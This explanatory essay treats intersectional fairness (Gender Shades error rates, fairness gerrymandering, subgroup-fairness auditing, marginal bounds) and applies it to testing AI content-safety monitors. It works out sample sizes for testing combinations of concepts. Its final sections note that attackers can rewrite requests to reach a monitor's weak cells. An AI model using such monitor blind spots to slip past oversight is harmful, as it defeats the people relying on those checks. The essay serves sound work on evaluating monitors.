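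In Moore v Hughes Helicopters, the obstacle was sample size. The plaintiff had statistics showing a large gap between men and women in supervisory jobs. Because she had complained of discrimination as a Black woman, the court would not let her represent all women, so she had to prove her case with figures for Black women alone. There were so few Black women that two promotions would have closed their gap, and the court found no discriminatory effect.

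Combinations can also receive too much weight. In Payne v Travenol, two Black women proved racial discrimination at a pharmaceutical plant, but the court had not allowed them to represent Black men, who received no remedy. Crenshaw argues that discrimination against Black women may resemble what white women or Black men experience, add the two together, or be specific to Black women. So figures for race or sex alone are sometimes the right evidence.

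### Error rates in Gender Shades

In *Gender Shades*, Buolamwini and Gebru (2018) measured the problem in software that classifies people as male or female from a photograph. They collected official portraits of 1,270 members of parliament from three African and three Nordic countries. A dermatologist assigned each person a skin type on a six-point scale, and the researchers divided the scale into lighter and darker halves. They then tested products from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Face++.

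| | Share of photographs | Microsoft errors | Face++ errors | IBM errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 100% | 6.3% | 10.0% | 12.1% |
| Women | 44.6% | 10.7% | 21.3% | 20.3% |
| Men | 55.4% | 2.6% | 0.7% | 5.6% |
| Darker skin | 46.4% | 12.9% | 16.5% | 22.4% |
| Lighter skin | 53.6% | 0.7% | 4.7% | 3.2% |
| Darker women | 21.3% | 20.8% | 34.5% | 34.7% |
| Darker men | 25.0% | 6.0% | 0.7% | 12.0% |
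| Lighter women | 23.3% | 1.7% | 6.0% | 7.1% |
| Lighter men | 30.3% | 0.0% | 0.8% | 0.3% |

The paper defines these errors as the share of "male" or "female" labels that were wrong. We read them as the share of each group that the software misclassified, because that fits the group sizes much better.

Testing sex and skin type separately would have revealed a problem but understated it. Microsoft's error rate was 10.7% for women and 12.9% for people with darker skin, but 20.8% for women with darker skin. An unbalanced test set would have hidden more of the problem. In IJB-A, a US government benchmark, 59.4% of the people were men with lighter skin and only 4.4% were women with darker skin. If IBM's error rate for each of the four groups had stayed the same on IJB-A, its overall error rate would have been 5.1% instead of 12.1%.

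For Face++, the effect of skin type depended on sex. Darker skin made almost no difference for men but raised the error rate for women from 6.0% to 34.5%. IBM's results don't require such an interaction. If sex and skin type each shifted the score by a fixed amount, as the shortcuts in UrbanCars roughly did, the error rate for darker women would be about 54%, more than IBM's actual 34.7%. This estimate is rough because IBM misclassified only about one lighter man.

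The error rates also don't show what caused the failure. Among the South African portraits, which were of consistently good quality, Microsoft misclassified 23.8% of darker women and nobody else, so differences in photography between countries can't be the whole explanation. Skin colour may not be the cause either. *Understanding Unequal Gender Classification Accuracy from Face Images* (2018) changed only the skin tone in each picture, using a close copy of the benchmark and an open-source classifier. *Understanding Fairness of Gender Classification Algorithms Across Gender-Race Groups* (2020) reports that this had a minimal effect. Buolamwini and Gebru had already suggested that darker skin might go with facial shapes or styles of presentation that were rare in the training data.

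### What later audits found

The three companies soon released new versions. *Actionable Auditing* (Raji and Buolamwini, 2019) repeated the test and found that overall error had fallen by 5.7 to 8.3 percentage points. Error for darker women had fallen by 17.7 to 30.4 points within seven months. The paper also tested systems from Amazon and Kairos, which the first audit had not covered. Their overall error rates were 8.7% and 6.6%, but their error rates for darker women were 31.4% and 22.5%. Based on the benchmark's make-up, darker women accounted for about three quarters of each system's errors.

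General-purpose models now do this task well on average. *Demographic and Linguistic Bias Evaluation in Omnimodal Language Models* (2026) reports an accuracy of 97.5% for a Gemini model on one collection of images. But one subgroup could still have an error rate much higher than the overall 2.5%. If the collection had the same proportion of darker-skinned women as the parliamentary portraits, and all the errors were on images of those women, the error rate for that group would be 11.7%.

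### Fairness gerrymandering

The separate tests in Gender Shades at least showed disparities in the right direction, but separate tests can also miss a disparity entirely. *Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering* (Kearns, Neel and colleagues, 2017) describes a classifier that gives a positive decision only to Black men and white women. The table shows the same pattern using skin type instead of race, with all four groups equally common.

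| Positive decisions | Darker skin | Lighter skin | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 100% | 0% | 50% |
| Women | 0% | 100% | 50% |
| Both | 50% | 50% | 50% |

Each sex and each skin type receives positive decisions half the time, but those decisions go to everyone in two of the four combinations of sex and skin type and to no one in the other two. The rule has the same form as the one for false posts on the traffic forum, where neither the caption nor the photo alone was informative. The name comes from political gerrymandering, the drawing of electoral boundaries to produce a desired result, but a classifier can produce this pattern without anyone intending it.

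Milder versions occur in practice. *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, a 2026 survey, reports that in 2019 experiments, common fairness methods often met their requirements for each attribute while substantially violating them for combinations of attributes. But the separate measurements are not always misleading. Molina and Loiseau (2022) note in *Bounding and Approximating Intersectional Fairness through Marginal Fairness* that in earlier experiments on several classifiers and datasets, the separate and combined measures of unfairness were sometimes unrelated, sometimes correlated and sometimes equal.

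Kearns and colleagues propose a stricter requirement, subgroup fairness. For every group in a large, specified collection,

share of the population in the group × |overall positive rate − the group's positive rate| ≤ γ

where γ is the amount of unfairness that someone is willing to accept. In the table, each cell contains a quarter of the population and differs from the overall rate by 50 points, so its weighted gap is 0.25 × 0.5 = 0.125. A version for false positives compares false positive rates instead, and uses the share of the population that both belongs to the group and should receive a negative decision.

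Kearns and colleagues consider only groups that a simple rule can define, such as a combination of attributes or a threshold on a weighted sum of them. Without this limit, any imperfect classifier would count as unfair to the group of people it got wrong. They also weight groups by size so that tiny groups, whose rates nobody can estimate reliably, don't dominate the result.

### Why finding the worst group is hard

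Ten yes-or-no attributes define 1,024 complete combinations, and many more groups if a definition can leave some attributes out. Checking each group soon becomes impractical as attributes are added. Kearns and colleagues proved that the search is equivalent to a known problem in learning theory, which means no shortcut works in every case.

Suppose an auditor has found that darker women in the table never receive a positive decision. The auditor can now predict the classifier's decisions by guessing "negative" for darker women and "positive" for everyone else. That guess is right for all of the darker women and for two thirds of the others, which makes 75% overall. In general, if half of all decisions are positive, a group with an unusually high positive rate and a weighted gap of γ gives a rule with an accuracy of

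1/2 + 2γ

For a group with an unusually low rate, the auditor reverses the guess. Conversely, anyone who finds a simple rule that uses the protected attributes to predict the decisions better than chance has found a group that the classifier treats differently.

Auditing is therefore as hard as weak agnostic learning, which means finding a rule that does slightly better than chance in a collection that may not contain a perfect one. Under standard assumptions in complexity theory, no fast algorithm can always do this, even for simple combinations of attributes. But this is a worst-case result, and ordinary methods such as logistic regression often succeed on real data. If a method can learn to predict a classifier's decisions on some dataset, an auditor can use it to search for unfair groups in that dataset.

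### The learner and the auditor

Kearns and colleagues built a training method around this search. Unlike group DRO, it doesn't need a list of groups in advance, because it finds them during training through a game between two algorithms:

1. The learner picks the classifier with the lowest sum of prediction error and penalties for unfairness.
2. The auditor looks for the group with the largest weighted gap. If the gap exceeds γ, the auditor adds a penalty for it.
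3. The learner picks a new classifier in response to the average of all the penalties so far, and the auditor responds to the average of all the classifiers so far.

After many rounds, the system has a mixture of classifiers and picks one at random for each decision. A more elaborate version provably comes close to the most accurate fair mixture in a reasonable number of rounds, but only if both players can solve their learning problems perfectly.

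The researchers tested the simpler version on data about 1,994 US communities, predicting which were in the top 30% for violent crime. The auditor could define groups using 18 attributes, mostly about race. Most runs stabilized after 6,000 to 8,000 rounds. Error was about 12% when the worst group found had a weighted gap of 0.025, and 21% when the auditor could find no gap. Predicting low crime everywhere would give an error of 30%, so removing the last of the measured unfairness halved the classifier's advantage over that trivial rule. The researchers measured error and fairness on the training data, so the results don't show how well the fairness would carry over to other communities.

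An auditor that relies on an imperfect search can also miss the worst group. In *Intersectional Fairness via Mixed-Integer Optimization*, Němeček, Kozdoba and colleagues (2026) replaced the search with an optimisation method that can prove it has found the worst combination of attributes. On five sets of US census data, they also searched the broader class of groups that Kearns and colleagues use. They ran out of time before proving they had found the worst group in that class, but they consistently found groups with notably larger gaps than the earlier method did. A developer using the earlier method might therefore certify a classifier as fair when it isn't.

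One of these datasets had 138,554 people and 12 protected attributes, which define about 56 million groups, or 404 times the number of people. Němeček and colleagues never had to constrain more than 47 groups in a training run, because fixing the worst few brought the gaps for the rest below the limit they had set. On new data, the largest gap was usually less than 1.5 times that limit.

### When separate error rates limit the combined one

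Testing concepts separately does put some limit on the error in their combinations. A cell's errors can't outnumber the errors in the whole group that contains it, so

error rate in the cell ≤ error rate in the group ÷ the cell's share of the group

Darker women made up 47.8% of the women in Gender Shades. Microsoft's error rate for women was 10.7%, so its error rate for darker women could be at most 10.7% / 0.478 = 22.4%. The measured rate was 20.8%, close to that maximum.

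The limit rises quickly as more concepts are combined. Suppose a test set has balanced, independent yes-or-no concepts, and a monitor has a 5% error rate whether a given concept is present or absent. Its error rate is then at most 10% for any combination of two concepts, 20% for three, 40% for four and 80% for five. For six or more, the separate tests set no limit.

Molina and Loiseau measure unfairness as the logarithm of the ratio between two groups' rates of receiving the same decision, taking the largest value over all pairs of groups and all decisions. They prove that the unfairness for combined attributes is at most the sum of the unfairness for each attribute if the attributes are independent of one another, both in the population and among people who receive the same decision.

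The gerrymandering table meets the first condition but not the second. Sex does not predict skin type in the whole population, but it determines skin type completely among people with a positive decision. The separate unfairness values are all zero, while the combined unfairness is infinite.

For yes-or-no decisions, the two conditions are stricter than they look. Let p be the overall positive rate, p + x the rate for women and p + y the rate for people with darker skin. The conditions then fix both rates for darker women:

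positive rate = (p + x)(p + y) / p

negative rate = (1 − p − x)(1 − p − y) / (1 − p)

These must add up to 1, which happens only if x × y = 0. So at most one of the two attributes can affect the decision. For a monitor that either flags a text or doesn't, the exact result applies only if at most one concept changes how often it flags. Molina and Loiseau concede that real data almost never meet their conditions.

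The sum can still serve as an estimate. Adding logarithms is the same as multiplying ratios, so we can test the estimate on the error rates in Gender Shades. IBM's error rate was 3.6 times as high for women as for men and 7 times as high for darker skin as for lighter skin, so the estimated ratio between the worst and best subgroups is about 25. The measured ratio was about 116. For Face++, the estimate was 107 and the measured ratio was 49. The estimate was therefore too low for IBM and too high for Face++, though both comparisons are rough because the lowest error rates are based on a handful of errors.

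For attributes that are not independent, Molina and Loiseau prove a looser bound that adds

2√2 × s / √δ

to the sum. Here s measures how far the attributes are from meeting the two conditions, and δ is the share of comparisons between people that the bound may ignore. With the δ of 0.1 that they used, even an s of 0.1 adds 0.89, which multiplies the permitted ratio by about 2.4. The ignored tenth could also contain the groups that fare worst.

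They tested these ideas on records of 2.5 million people from the 1990 US census, using a classifier that predicted poverty and 12 selections of eight protected attributes. The sum was reasonably close to the true combined unfairness on average, but the bounds were too loose to be of much use. The sum was a poor estimate on artificial data in which each of 1,024 cells had its own random rate. Every separate rate averaged over 512 cells, so the differences cancelled out and the sum was close to zero.

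The paper's most practical proposal is to measure some attributes together and others separately. An algorithm starts with each attribute in its own group, then repeatedly merges the two groups whose merger brings the data closest to meeting the conditions, as long as every resulting cell contains some data. This improved the estimates, which converge on the true value as the dataset grows. A monitor's developers could similarly test topic and format jointly if they expect the two to interact, and test less important concepts separately.

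### The cost of testing ten concepts jointly

To measure an error rate to within 5 percentage points at 95% confidence, a tester needs

n = 1.96² × 0.5 × 0.5 / 0.05² = 384.2

or 385 examples, assuming the least favourable case of an error rate near 50%. Ten yes-or-no concepts give 2¹⁰ = 1,024 cells, so measuring every cell this precisely takes 1,024 × 385 = 394,240 examples.

Testing only pairs takes far fewer examples. Any two of the ten concepts form four cells, and if the concepts are balanced and independent in the test set, each cell contains a quarter of the examples. A set of 4 × 385 = 1,540 examples therefore gives every cell of all 45 pairs 385 examples, because each example counts towards every pair. Each example has to be labelled for all ten concepts, which makes 15,400 labels.

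These 1,540 examples are too few to measure three-way effects precisely, meaning cases where the way two concepts combine depends on a third. Each combination of three concepts has only about 193 examples, which gives its error rate a margin of 7 points. Testing for a three-way effect requires comparing eight such combinations, which raises the margin to about 20 points. Most of the 1,024 complete combinations would have two examples or fewer, and if the examples were assigned at random, about 227 would have none.

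The target counts as one of the concepts in a combination. If harmfulness is one of the ten, a pair such as "harmless and long" has 385 examples, but "harmless, long and about security", the case missing from the Gemini tests, combines three concepts. Giving each of the eight combinations of these three concepts 385 examples takes 3,080 in total.

Testing pairs of concepts can still detect a severe failure in a larger combination. If a monitor fails on every example that contains three particular concepts and on no others, its error rate is 50% when any two of them are present. The rate falls to 25% if the failure requires four concepts, and to 6.25% if it requires six, which is hard to distinguish from ordinary errors.

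Several practical problems increase the number of examples needed. The 45 pairs have 180 cells, so about nine of the 95% intervals will miss the true rate by chance. Making all 180 intervals hold at once takes about 5,300 examples. A margin of 5 points is also too wide for false alarms in ordinary traffic, where the difference between 0.1% and 1% matters. The calculation also assumes a balanced test set. If each concept appeared independently in 10% of real traffic, a tester would have to label 38,500 random examples to find 385 that contained a given pair.

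Kearns and colleagues point out that the amount of data need not grow exponentially with the number of concepts, but this holds only if each cell's error is weighted by the cell's size. By a standard bound, about 2,100 examples are enough to estimate the monitor's errors in each of the 1,024 cells, as a share of the whole test set, to within 5 points for all cells at once. But in a balanced set, each cell holds only 0.1% of the examples, so a complete failure in one cell would raise that share by only 0.1 points, well within the 5-point margin.

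### Which groups to count

The main objection to subgroup fairness is to this same weighting. Molina and Loiseau argue that it fails to protect minorities because it permits very unequal treatment of a small enough group. With a γ of 0.01, a classifier could reject everyone in a group that made up 1% of the population and still pass, whatever the overall rejection rate. But without the weighting, the worst measured group may be the one with the most sampling error. Němeček and colleagues accept that ignoring groups with little data is a shortcoming, though they still see value in checking all the groups that have enough.

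Someone also has to decide how to divide people into groups. *Inherent Limitations of AI Fairness* (Buyl and De Bie, 2022) notes that disability covers very different conditions, and that people report their ethnicity differently at different times and places. Many people don't want to disclose such information, often because they distrust the organisation that asks. Developers may also overlook a group entirely. The paper quotes one technology worker who expected to learn of a problem only when "someone raises hell online".

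Testing finer groups doesn't always reveal more unfairness. In 1973, the University of California, Berkeley admitted 44% of male applicants and 35% of female applicants. But within most of the departments that Buyl and De Bie examine, women had the higher admission rate. More women had applied to departments that rejected most applicants of either sex. This is Simpson's paradox, in which combining groups reverses a pattern found within them.

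Some methods avoid a fixed list of groups. *Multiaccuracy* (2018) describes an auditor that looks for patterns in a classifier's errors without any labels for race or skin colour. Correcting the patterns it found substantially reduced a gender classifier's errors on the parliamentary portraits, although the audit used few examples.

Lee, Antonio and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Learning with Multitype Protected Attributes*, instead add a training penalty for any statistical dependence between a model's predictions and all the protected attributes together. The penalty can handle continuous attributes such as age without dividing them into bands. In one example, the model predicted whether defendants would reoffend. Penalising only the gap between white defendants and everyone else reduced that gap but left gaps between the sexes and between ethnic groups. Penalising dependence on all the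 attributes together gave similar average predictions for every combination of sex and ethnicity. The computation grows with the square of the number of examples, and a stronger penalty makes the predictions less accurate.

### Content instead of people

The same arithmetic applies to monitors. Suppose a monitor wrongly flags only short texts about security and long texts about other topics, and flags all of them. If each combination of topic and length has the same number of harmless texts, the false positive rate is 50% for security texts, for other texts, for short texts and for long texts. An auditor could search for such combinations as Kearns and colleagues do, by training a simple model to predict from topic, length and wording which harmless texts the monitor will flag. A penalty like that of Lee and colleagues could treat prompt length as a continuous quantity, if developers applied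 it only to harmless examples.

Fairness tests have a different aim, however. They compare how a system treats people, and unequal treatment can be wrong in itself. A monitor's cells are combinations of content, and the operator wants few errors in each, whether or not the rates are equal. Raising the error rate on short prompts to match the rate on long ones would only make the monitor less useful. Equal rates of positive decisions make even less sense as a goal when one of the concepts is harmfulness, because the monitor should flag harmful text more often than harmless text.

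Unlike people, who usually can't change their group to suit a classifier, attackers can rewrite their requests. This makes it risky to weight cells by their share of traffic when measuring missed attacks. A weak cell that contains 0.1% of today's attacks could contain most of them once attackers discover it, so the error rate in the worst cell matters more than any weighted figure. Weighting by traffic is reasonable for false alarms, because a rare kind of harmless text produces few of them. But when that text is associated with a group of people, as with harmless comments in African American English, the objection to down-weighting small groups applies to false alarms too.

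Lawmakers have named the attributes that fairness tests must cover, typically 10 to 20 according to Molina and Loiseau, but no such list exists for the concepts that might affect a monitor. Testers can, however, write content to fill an empty cell, which they can't do with people, and they can write the same request in two forms. Suppose they give a monitor 385 requests, each in a short and a long version, and its verdict differs between versions for 10% of them. The margin of error for the difference in error rates is then about 3 points, compared with up to 7 if the short and long requests had been unrelated.
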